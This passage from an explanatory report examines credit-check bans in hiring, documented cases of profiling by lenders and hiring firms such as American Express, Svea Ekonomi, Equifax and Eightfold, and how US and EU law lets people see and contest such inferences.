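People with the worst credit seem to have gained. In *“No More Credit Score”*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found that employment rose among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest average credit scores, especially in government and in better-paid jobs. By another estimate, job seekers in financial distress found work about seven weeks sooner.

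But when the bans stopped employers from checking credit, they began to ask more often for education and experience, as Ballance and colleagues found in a large database of job adverts. Employment fell in neighbourhoods with credit scores slightly above the lowest. Overall, the bans led to relatively worse outcomes for Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling to low scores. For example, a 21-year-old who has always paid her bills but has no degree would be likely to lose out.

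Employers may also have advertised fewer jobs. According to *Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, new vacancies fell by about 12% relative to trend in the average county after a ban. Vacancies in exempt occupations didn't fall, so a local downturn is a less likely explanation, provided that exempt and affected jobs would otherwise have followed the same path. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, a 2019 paper, reports no sign that the two groups were diverging before the bans, though nobody can test the assumption directly. A 12% fall still seems large for the loss of one screening tool.

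Bans on employer credit checks were partly meant to help Black applicants, who have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans instead reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 3 percentage points. The working-paper version also reports that involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers rose by 4 percentage points, which suggests that the checks had helped employers choose people who would last in the job.

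Their explanation is that the effect of a ban depends on how precise the banned information is compared with whatever the employer uses instead. They estimate that interviews and other screening methods are less precise for Black applicants, so a credit record is more useful to them for standing out.

Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well, and an employer hires anyone with at least a 65% chance of doing it well. Interviews are right about 75% of White applicants but only 60% of Black applicants. A White applicant who interviews well therefore has a 75% chance of being good and gets the job, while a Black applicant who interviews equally well has a 60% chance and doesn't. If the employer also uses a credit check that is right 65% of the time for everyone and makes its mistakes independently of the interview, a Black applicant who passes both has a 74% chance of being good. The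 employer then hires about 27 in every 100 Black applicants, compared with none if the state bans the check.

White applicants gain from the ban in this example because, without the credit check, the employer also hires those who interview well but have bad credit. These applicants have only a 62% chance of being good.

This argument fits with Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores are less precise for under-served groups, because a noisy credit record can still help an applicant if the interview is noisier. The argument also means better interviews would reduce the harm from a ban, since the applicants in the example lose out only because interviewers are so often wrong about them.

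The evidence is mixed. The research behind the seven-week estimate found no sign that workers and jobs were worse matched after the bans, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in involuntary job losses. Both findings could be right, because Bartik and Nelson looked at Black workers in particular, while the other estimate covers people of all races in financial distress.

These results don't justify Facebook searches. Taking information away from employers can hurt good applicants only if the information helps identify them, and the recruiters' Facebook ratings didn't predict performance. An employer who gave up such searches would probably lose nothing and would no longer come across an applicant's religion by accident.

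## Documented cases in lending and hiring

The studies so far measure how profiles perform across many people. In a few cases, customer complaints, lawsuits or official investigations have shown how a company used a profile and what happened to the people it described.

The strength of the evidence in these cases varies. An allegation is one side's claim, an admission comes from the company itself, and a finding comes from a court, tribunal or regulator that has examined the evidence. Companies usually settle without admitting the allegations, so a large settlement does not prove them true.

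| Case | Data behind the profile | How firmly the facts are established |
|---|---|---|
| American Express, 2008 | Where customers shopped | The company admitted using shopping patterns |
| CompuCredit, 2008 | Types of merchant, cash advances | A regulator alleged it; the company settled |
| Svea Ekonomi, 2018 | Age, gender, language, place of residence | A tribunal found it |
| Experian Netherlands, 2025 | Unpaid bills, debts, bankruptcies | A regulator found it; the company admitted it |
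| Equifax, 2022 | Ordinary credit files | The company admitted the wrong scores, but not liability |
| Spokeo, 2012 | Social networks and other sources | A regulator alleged it; the company settled |
| Fama, 2020 | Posts a worker had liked | The worker described the report publicly |
| Predictim, 2018 | Babysitters' posts | Journalists saw the ratings |
| Eightfold, 2026 | Applications and, allegedly, online data | Job seekers allege it; the company denies it |

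### American Express and the customers of other people's shops

In October 2008, Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, learned by letter that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. According to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009), he had a FICO score of 764 and said he had never paid late or gone over his limit. One reason in the letter was that other people who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor record of repaying American Express.

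Johnson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he remembered using the card at Amazon, Walmart, Starbucks, Federal Express and the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday. American Express refused to tell customers whether particular shops had counted against them.

Shopping at stores this popular could hardly have been a strong sign of default risk. Suppose 5% of cardholders default and 60% of cardholders use a certain supermarket. Even if every defaulter shopped there, only 8.3% of its customers would default. If 70% of defaulters shopped there, which is more realistic, the rate would be 5.8%. The rate could be far higher among customers of a pawnshop that only 1% of cardholders use. So either the model gave Johnson's shopping little weight, or it relied on smaller shops or combinations of shops that he didn't mention.

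American Express at first defended the practice, saying in a statement quoted by UPI that it was trying to balance customers' needs with prudent management of credit risk. Two days after ABC's report, the company said that it had stopped. *'GMA' Gets Answers* (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009) reports that the company acknowledged using shopping patterns as a "contributing factor" in some cuts but denied ever having a blacklist of merchants. It said it dropped the practice because it confused customers, which does not mean that shopping patterns failed to predict repayment.

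Despite the admission, it is unclear why Johnson lost $7,000 of credit. The letter also cited his debt level, repayment history and length of credit history, though Johnson said none of them justified a cut. A spokeswoman later told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the models contained hundreds of variables and that shopping patterns were never the only reason for a reduction. She said debt relative to financial resources mattered most. She wouldn't explain how the company had used the shopping data because the models were proprietary, and she wouldn't discuss Johnson's account because of privacy rules.

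A lower limit can also damage a customer's credit score, because scores depend partly on how much of the limit the customer uses. Someone who owes $1,900 is using 18% of a $10,800 limit but 50% of a $3,800 limit. American Express never restored Johnson's limit, and he told the newspaper that he now used his credit cards only to stop the banks from closing them.

Robert Manning, a consumer finance specialist quoted by UPI, thought the company had crossed an ethical line. ABC reported that careful people may move to discount shops when times are hard. If worse-off customers already shop there, a model like this could lower a careful person's credit limit because they started to economise.

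### CompuCredit's list of merchants

CompuCredit marketed Visa cards to people with poor credit. In June 2008, the FTC sued it over several practices, including a scoring model that it had not properly disclosed. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) alleges that the model reduced people's credit limits for taking cash advances or for using their cards with these kinds of merchant:

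- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors
- personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars and nightclubs
- pool and billiard halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

The complaint does not explain how CompuCredit chose these merchants or what it inferred from each. The company probably compared past customers' spending with their repayments. Retreaded tyres cost less than new ones, so buying them may be a sign that money is short, and a couple who see a marriage counsellor may be about to divorce and have to pay for two homes. But some people buy retreads out of thrift, and counselling may keep a couple together. A customer who learned of the rule could protect their credit limit by paying the counsellor in cash, without becoming any more likely to repay.

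The FTC objected that CompuCredit's marketing contradicted how it set credit limits. The company had promoted credit of up to $3,250 and told new cardholders they could use it whenever and wherever they wanted. Its mailings invited people to withdraw cash, but withdrawals then counted against them in its scoring model. In early 2005, CompuCredit added a warning that it might change limits because of "behavior scoring", but the FTC considered the small, dense print inadequate.

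According to the complaint, CompuCredit sometimes cut limits below what customers already owed and then charged them for being over the limit. The company had opened more than four million accounts of this type. The FTC did not say how many of these customers lost credit because of a purchase.

CompuCredit settled with the FTC in December 2008. The FTC estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in account credits, and a separate settlement with the FDIC, a banking regulator, added a $2.4 million penalty. The credits reversed fees, and much of the FTC's case concerned a different card, on which up to $185 in poorly disclosed charges left customers with as little as $115 of a $300 limit. The $114 million therefore does not measure the harm done by the scoring model.

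The company admitted no violation. The settlement required it to clearly disclose restrictions on the credit initially available and barred misleading claims about credit limits. The FTC did not allege that the model predicted badly, or that a lender may never consider a visit to a marriage counsellor. Under the terms as the FTC described them, a lender could have continued to score purchases if it explained its restrictions clearly.

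### A refusal based on group statistics

The Finnish case is better established because a tribunal examined the reasons for one refusal. In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the company made the decision.

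Neither Svea's own records nor the man's credit file showed any missed payments. The company relied on a score from an outside service and didn't ask about his income. The service gave him points for his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Finland's Swedish speakers. He was a Finnish-speaking man from a thinly populated rural area.

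The tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish. If the score is a simple sum of points, he missed the cut-off by no more than the smaller of the point differences for sex and language. His payment record was clean, but a file that lists only defaults looks the same for a careful payer and for someone who has never borrowed.

When he asked for the reasons, Svea first replied that it didn't have to give any. It then said that such scoring services do not consider an individual's creditworthiness, so their results can differ from an applicant's real situation, and it accepted that this might seem unfair. Hildebrandt warned about people who forget this difference when they use group profiles, but Svea knew about it when it used the score.

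Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018, the tribunal ruled that the refusal was multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. The company objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria, and that the ruling affected every lender that uses statistical scoring. It announced an appeal but never filed one, so the ruling is final.

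The tribunal went too far in stating that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. An address can be a weak predictor, as the insurer's postcode was for health. The stronger objection is that the address showed very little about this applicant, and the lender could have asked for information about his income. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the score was accurate on average.

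In a separate ruling a year later, Finland's data protection authority found that Svea Ekonomi could not use a fixed upper age limit to assess creditworthiness, because age alone doesn't show whether a person can or will pay (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). The authority ordered Svea to change its methods and explain the logic of its credit decision to the person who had complained.

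According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman believed that other lenders scored people in similar ways. In April 2026, the Finnish financial supervisor reported that some credit institutions had still not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law (FIN-FSA, 2026).

### Experian's Dutch credit scores

People in the Netherlands complained to the data protection authority, the AP, that companies had refused them credit or demanded large deposits without explanation. Some had to pay a deposit before they could switch energy supplier. The AP traced the problem to credit scores from Experian, which supplied reports to telecom companies, online shops and landlords.

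DLA Piper's *Dutch DPA fines Experian €2.7m for breaches of the GDPR* (2025) explains that Experian had combined public records, such as the trade register, with customer data bought from telecom and energy companies. The database included debts, bankruptcies and late or missed payments. A customer who had disputed a phone bill could therefore have trouble renting from an unrelated landlord, although the Dutch DPA's published reasons don't include such an example.

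The AP found that Experian had not properly informed people, and had not shown that all the data were strictly necessary for judging creditworthiness. It also criticised how long Experian kept the data. Experian had earlier argued that the AP's position was "contrary to established regulatory positions in our other EU markets", according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines US data processor Experian* (2024). After the AP rejected its objection in October 2025, Experian accepted a €2.7 million fine. DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog hands €2.7 m fine to credit score firm Experian* (2025) reports that the company admitted acting unlawfully. It had stopped its Dutch credit rating service in January 2025 and promised to delete the database.

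The AP did not find that the scores were inaccurate. Some of the people who complained may have had unpaid bills that could reasonably worry a supplier. But its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experian Fined €2.7m For GDPR Breach in Netherlands* that people who didn't know about the credit check couldn't verify whether the data were right. Because of this lack of notice, the complaints also can't be used to estimate how many people were wrongly refused.

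### Wrong scores from ordinary credit data

A credit score can also be wrong without any inference from shopping or social media data. Between 17 March and 8 April 2022, a coding error at Equifax, one of the three national US credit bureaus, distorted some figures calculated from credit reports and changed some of the scores sent to lenders. Equifax said the reports were unaffected, so a person who checked theirs for errors would have found nothing to dispute.

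Equifax said in August 2022 that most scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 people had seen a shift of 25 points or more. It added that a shift did not necessarily mean a worse credit decision. Some scores did move without crossing any lender's cut-off, but even a small shift can matter to someone near one. If a lender requires 660, a score that is eight points too low would disqualify an applicant whose correct score is 665.

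In a letter to Equifax, released by Senator Warren's office, US senators cited a large bank's report that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of eight points. They also criticised Equifax for not alerting consumers. Equifax had told lenders about the problem months before its public statement.

Nydia Jenkins, a Florida woman who sued that August, alleged that her credit score had been 130 points too low and that, as a result, she lost a car loan and took a more expensive one. Equifax asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it could reasonably read the legal duty of accuracy as not covering credit scores. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge let the claim proceed under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on consumer reports.

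Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Act (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The settlement covers about four million people, or about $25 each before legal fees and other costs. Only those who submit a claim will share the money, so each of them will probably get more.

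The *Settlement Agreement* (2026) states that it is not an admission of liability. Equifax has admitted that scores were wrong, but no court has established how many people paid more or lost a loan. The error affected millions of people within three weeks at a closely regulated company using standard data, and a company that scores bank transactions or web activity could make a similar mistake.

### Spokeo's profiles for recruiters

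The hiring cases usually contain less evidence about outcomes than the lending cases because employers rarely tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. The people-search site Spokeo combined information from social networks and many other sources into profiles that could include a person's age, hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs. In 2012, the FTC alleged that the company had marketed these profiles to recruiters and human resources departments with advertising that encouraged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume".

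The FTC argued that selling profiles for use in hiring made Spokeo a consumer reporting agency, and that it had not taken the required steps to ensure that its reports were accurate and that buyers used them lawfully. Spokeo had changed its terms in 2010 to say that it wasn't such an agency, but the FTC considered this insufficient because the company did nothing to stop existing users from relying on profiles in hiring. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle and said it had never intended to act as a consumer reporting agency. The settlement did not identify any applicant who had lost a job because of a profile.

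Thomas Robins, who sued Spokeo over his profile, came closer to describing a personal harm. He alleged that the profile portrayed him as a wealthy married father in his fifties with a job and a graduate degree, and that all of this was false. Most of these errors sound flattering, but Robins was unemployed and argued that employers might think him overqualified, expect him to want a high salary, or assume that he wouldn't move because of his family.

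The courts spent years deciding whether Robins had suffered the kind of harm that allows a person to sue in federal court. The US Supreme Court sent that question back to a lower court in 2016, and the lower court ruled in his favour in 2017. Neither court decided whether his profile had kept him from getting a job. To prove that, an applicant would need to know which employers had looked at the profile and what they thought of it, and Spokeo's website offered no way to find out.

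### Flagged likes and rated babysitters

Some companies search job applicants' social media and send the employer a report. In January 2020, a US worker described on Twitter a background report from one of them, Fama Technologies. It was more than 300 pages long and flagged a particular swear word in tweets the worker had liked. Fama's general position is that it identifies posts that fit an employer's criteria and leaves the decision to the employer.

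An employer learns almost nothing about an applicant from a swear word, even when keyword software identifies it correctly. Zhang and colleagues found swearing on about half of the job seekers' pages they examined, so screening for it would flag about half the applicants. A like is even weaker evidence, since people like posts to be friendly, to save them for later or because a joke made them laugh. If an employer screened for disloyalty, all 14 people who liked Nadia's post about quitting could have that like on their reports.

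The worker's account is good evidence that such a report existed, but it isn't evidence that Fama's reports are usually like this or that an employer has rejected someone over a liked tweet.

In November 2018, the Washington Post reported that software from Predictim, a Californian start-up, scanned babysitters' Facebook, Twitter and Instagram accounts and gave parents ratings from 1 to 5 for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and a bad attitude. Sitters had to consent to the scan, but those who hesitated were told that the parent couldn't hire them until they did.

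One sitter in the article got the best possible rating for drug abuse but a 2 for bullying and for being disrespectful, and the system gave no reason. The mother who ordered the report couldn't tell whether the 2 came from a cruel message, a sarcastic joke or a software error. Sal Parsa, Predictim's chief executive, told the newspaper that the ratings might or might not reflect a sitter's real attributes.

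The journalist Brian Merchant then tried Predictim for Gizmodo on people he knew. It gave his babysitter, who is Black, a worse rating for disrespect than it gave a white friend who often swore online. Two people are too few to show racial bias, and Predictim denied that its software was biased. But Merchant knew both people well enough to see that the ratings were in the wrong order, which most parents choosing a new sitter could not do.

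Facebook and Twitter restricted Predictim's access to their users' data, and the company suspended its launch within weeks. Nobody had tested whether its ratings predicted how sitters behaved with children. Such prediction would be very hard because serious harm by babysitters is rare. As with the pregnancy flag, even a fairly accurate rating would mostly flag people who would never do anything wrong.

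### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In the newest hiring case, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the software company Eightfold in California in January 2026, alleging that it produced secret reports about applicants. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address. She got no interviews for these or any other jobs she applied for through Eightfold. Bhaumik has a master's degree and more than ten years' experience in project management.

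Their lawyers describe the software in Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, largely from Eightfold's own marketing and technical material. It gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, for a particular job. The process has three stages:

1. A language model compares the text of the applicant's profile with the job description. It can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
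2. The software calculates more specific features, such as the overlap in skills, whether the job is a natural next step, and how closely the applicant resembles the hiring manager and high-performing employees. One feature estimates how likely the person is to join a company of this kind.
3. A model combines the features into a score, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

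According to the complaint, Eightfold calls the result "likelihood of success". But its marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of outcomes, and these are employers' decisions. If the model learned mainly from them, a high score means that an applicant resembles people employers have chosen before, who may not have been the best at the job. The feature for whether someone would join could also penalise a person changing direction, such as a manager at a large bank who wants to work for a small charity.

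The two sides agree that Eightfold produces the scores, but disagree about the data. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity to describe people's behaviour, attitudes and intelligence. For Kistler's own applications, they make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no direct proof. The software also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

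Eightfold denies this. A spokesperson told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, that the product uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like." In a court filing described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company also denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports.

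That is hard to reconcile with its privacy policy, which, according to the complaint, lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as sources for candidate profiles. Both statements could be true if Eightfold uses such data to help employers find people who haven't applied, or to train its models, but not to score applicants. The dispute therefore depends on what data went into Kistler's score, which only Eightfold and possibly its customers can check.

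Kistler's claim is about procedure. She says she received no notice that anyone would compile a report on her, no copy of it and no chance to correct it before PayPal turned her down. She doesn't allege a specific error, because she has never seen the report. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," she told the New York Times, as quoted by National Law Review. Winning would not show that the score was wrong about her or that she would otherwise have got an interview.

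Her lawyers argue that an old law should cover new software, and they quote Senator William Proxmire, who complained in 1969 about a company with files on 45 million Americans. The files recorded drinking, marital troubles and adultery, mostly from conversations with neighbours. Four decades later, CompuCredit's alleged list covered some of the same subjects, using card payments as the source.

The case has moved to a federal court in California. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The court had not ruled when Eightfold filed its reply that July. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, so a ruling for Kistler would not establish what data Eightfold collected.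 Mobley v. Workday, another case against a hiring software company, is further along but concerns discrimination (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

### Why few cases become public

These cases prove that lenders have judged customers by other people's repayments and by group statistics, and that companies have sold ratings of people's character. They also include details that a statistical study would miss, such as American Express's explanation to Johnson. But they can't show how often such things happen. Suppose 10,000 people lose a loan or a job because of bad profiles. If 5% of them suspect a profile, a tenth of those complain, and one complaint in 50 reaches a newspaper or a court, the public hears of one case. The public would also hear of one case if there were only one victim, who found out and sued.

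The people whose cases become known are unusual. Johnson had a high score, no need for the extra credit and a career in public relations. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he went public partly because people in financial difficulty could not have challenged the company. Regulators may also choose cases that are easy to prove, and missing disclosures, as in the CompuCredit case, are much easier to prove than a faulty prediction.

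None of the lending cases here centred on cash-flow underwriting, although lenders now use it widely. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that the practice is harmless. If software misreads the self-employed carpenter's quarterly payments, the lender may say that the carpenter's income is too low, which sounds like an ordinary reason for refusal. To recognise the mistake, the carpenter would have to know how the software calculated income. Rejected job applicants usually get even less explanation, perhaps none.

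Companies also have legitimate reasons for keeping some details secret. If American Express had published its list of risky shops, customers and fraudsters could have avoided using the card there. But secrecy also hides errors, and settlements often end a case before a court has examined the model. CompuCredit never had to show in court how well visits to a marriage counsellor predicted missed payments, so nobody outside the company knows whether the rule worked.

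## What people can see, contest and correct under the law

US law requires lenders to explain cuts to credit limits, so American Express had to give Kevin Johnson reasons for cutting his. PayPal did not have to explain why it rejected Erin Kistler's job application, unless Eightfold's score counts as a consumer report. To challenge an inference, a person has to learn that it exists, see what it is based on and find someone with a duty to change it, and few laws help with all three.

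| Law | Learning of the inference | Seeing what it rests on | Changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Notice when a third party's report leads to a refusal | Facts on file and their sources | The agency must investigate disputed facts |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Notice of any refusal of credit | The main reasons, in a few words | No right to a review |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Notice of fully automated decisions | How the person's own data led to the result | Human review, and correction of inaccurate data |
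| State and city hiring laws (US) | Usually notice that the employer uses software | Rarely more than the kinds of data | Seldom any right |

### Consumer reports under US law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers much more than debts. In their complaint against Eightfold, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice quote its definition of a consumer report, which is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", and that companies use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to third parties.

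If a manager looks up Nadia's posts, nobody has supplied a report about her, so the Act gives her no rights. The Act also doesn't cover a bank that scores a customer from its own records, because it excludes information solely about a company's own dealings with a consumer. Data brokers' marketing lists also fall outside the Act as long as nobody uses them for credit or employment decisions. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, proposed to bring more brokers under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

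Where the Act applies, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a description of the applicant's rights. The Act also requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people what is in their files, including the sources, and investigate whatever they dispute.

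People can dispute incorrect facts in their files much more easily than inferences. Suppose an agency infers from Nadia's pharmacy payments that she is often ill. She can have a payment removed if her flatmate made it, but if every payment is hers, she has no incorrect entry to dispute. The agency may not have to show her the inference, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what agencies must disclose. She has a separate right to ask for a credit score.

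Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026) describes a July 2026 appeal ruling on a disputed credit report. A woman had handed her home to her lender in 2016 to avoid foreclosure, and a bankruptcy discharged her debts in 2018. Her credit report noted both events but also showed a mortgage balance of $145,952 and a final payment of $67,209 due in December 2055. She argued that the report gave a misleading impression of her credit. The court upheld the dismissal of her claim because she had not alleged a factual inaccuracy.

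Someone with a false entry in their credit report is in a better position to contest it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing debt after her card issuer had credited back the fees and interest. The judge let her sue three agencies for failing to investigate her disputes properly.

When Equifax was sued over miscalculated scores, it cited earlier cases about scores that were correctly reported but misleading. The judge found Equifax's coding error different, according to Duane Morris. So the duty of accuracy may cover a score that was miscalculated, but it probably doesn't cover one that follows its formula and still misjudges the person.

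### A lender's reasons for refusing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to every lender, whatever data it uses. A lender that refuses an application has to give the main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, within 30 days. The reasons must be specific, so "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. But according to the official commentary on the rule, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

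The self-employed carpenter's letter might therefore state only "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", without mentioning that the software used the median month, $650, as the carpenter's income. Even if the carpenter worked this out, this Act would not require the lender to recalculate.

Choosing which reasons to give an applicant takes judgement when a model has nearly 2,000 features, as Zhao and Cochran's did. Low balances, overdrafts and irregular deposits tend to occur together, so two reasonable ways of ranking them could put different reasons in the same applicant's letter.

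### When a software supplier becomes a reporting agency

In October 2024 the CFPB published a circular, a statement of how it reads the law, on algorithmic scores for workers. It took the broad view that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The same could be true if the company used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including the company's other customers.

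The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the withdrawal leaves the statute unchanged, so the courts have to interpret it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* says Kistler's case may be the first to claim that an AI tool can break the Act. The judge heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by September. She has to consider whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether the exemption for a company's own dealings with a consumer applies.

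Kistler's lawyers argue that Eightfold fits the definition because it evaluates applicants and gives the results to employers, who use them in hiring. They also point to its privacy policy, which covers inferences about people's behaviour, attitudes and intelligence, and allege that Eightfold keeps each applicant's data and can use them to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs. A Bloomberg Government article argues more generally that if consumer report data influence a hiring decision, the duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model decides.

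Eightfold replies that it only makes software for employers' own use, and that the Act does not cover "every party or software that touches consumer information" (July brief, quoted by MLex). Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, develops this defence in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, arguing that courts should ask who gathered the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. A company that sells database software is not a reporting agency, and in Polenberg's view neither is a developer whose software responds when an employer's applicant submits a CV.

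The defence can also point to a somewhat similar case against LinkedIn, which used to offer employers a search for people who had worked alongside a candidate. Applicants sued, claiming that the results were consumer reports. They lost, as reported in Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015). One of the judge's reasons was that members had given LinkedIn their own work histories. The law firm ZwillGen similarly suggests that if Eightfold's scores depend largely on what applicants supply, a court could see the applicants as controlling what the algorithm screens.

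Polenberg's point about control seems weak, because a credit bureau also calculates a score only when a lender asks, and the lender chooses the applicant. The database comparison doesn't fit well either, because a database returns what the employer put in, while Eightfold's model learned from hiring at many companies.

Eightfold's better argument is that Kistler's score may use no facts about her beyond those in her application. Other people's data would then have served only to train the model, much as experience trains a recruiter. The CFPB's circular would have treated such training as possibly enough to bring a company under the Act, but the Act's text doesn't settle the question. If the judge disagrees with the circular, the case will depend on whether Eightfold used outside data about Kistler, which is disputed.

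According to ZwillGen, if Kistler's theory succeeds, suppliers might need procedures for ensuring accuracy and handling disputes, and employers might have to send notices before rejecting people. Applicants would then see the report in time to correct a wrong job title. A score of 2.5 would still be hard to dispute, because no document proves that it should have been 4.

Where a person sues could also matter. Federal courts require a concrete injury, the issue that delayed Robins's claim against Spokeo for years. *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a June ruling that people can sue under the Act in California's state courts without such an injury, though the state's appeal courts are divided. Kistler filed in state court, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court.

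### When a score is a decision in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can insist on human involvement, give their own view and contest the decision. Until 2023, lenders seemed able to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the score recommended.

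The case that changed this, C-634/21, began when a German woman was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

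If that were right, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, had formally decided nothing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

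The Court of Justice did not define "strongly", so the ruling applies most clearly to lenders that use a cut-off score. Article 22 isn't limited to credit, so the ruling may also cover an employer who only opens the twenty highest-scoring CVs. It probably doesn't cover an employer who sees a score beside each CV but reads them all.

The second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

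That kind of explanation would help the carpenter much more than an American refusal letter. On reading "We would have approved you if your monthly income had been $2,900 instead of $650", the carpenter would see at once that the $650 is wrong. Nadia would get less help from being told that she would have been approved if her friends had better credit.

The right to correction remains the weakest of the European rights. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data, so opinions and inferences can count as personal data. But the right covers only inaccurate data and, as Häuselmann and Custers describe, nobody can prove a forecast wrong before its outcome is known.

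### The AI Act and the new credit rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except to detect fraud. It also classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, including systems that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only minor tasks, but not if they profile people.

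Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. People will also be able to ask the lender or employer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and the main elements of that decision. This right is broader than Article 22 because it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them for these systems until 2 December 2027.

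For borrowers, the revised Consumer Credit Directive matters sooner, because its national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders may not use social networks to assess creditworthiness, and applicants can ask for an explanation and a human review if the assessment was automated. The ban on social network data protects people who would never know to complain, but it would also exclude data that could help someone with little credit history.

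### State rules on automated decisions

Several US states now have their own rules, mostly about work.

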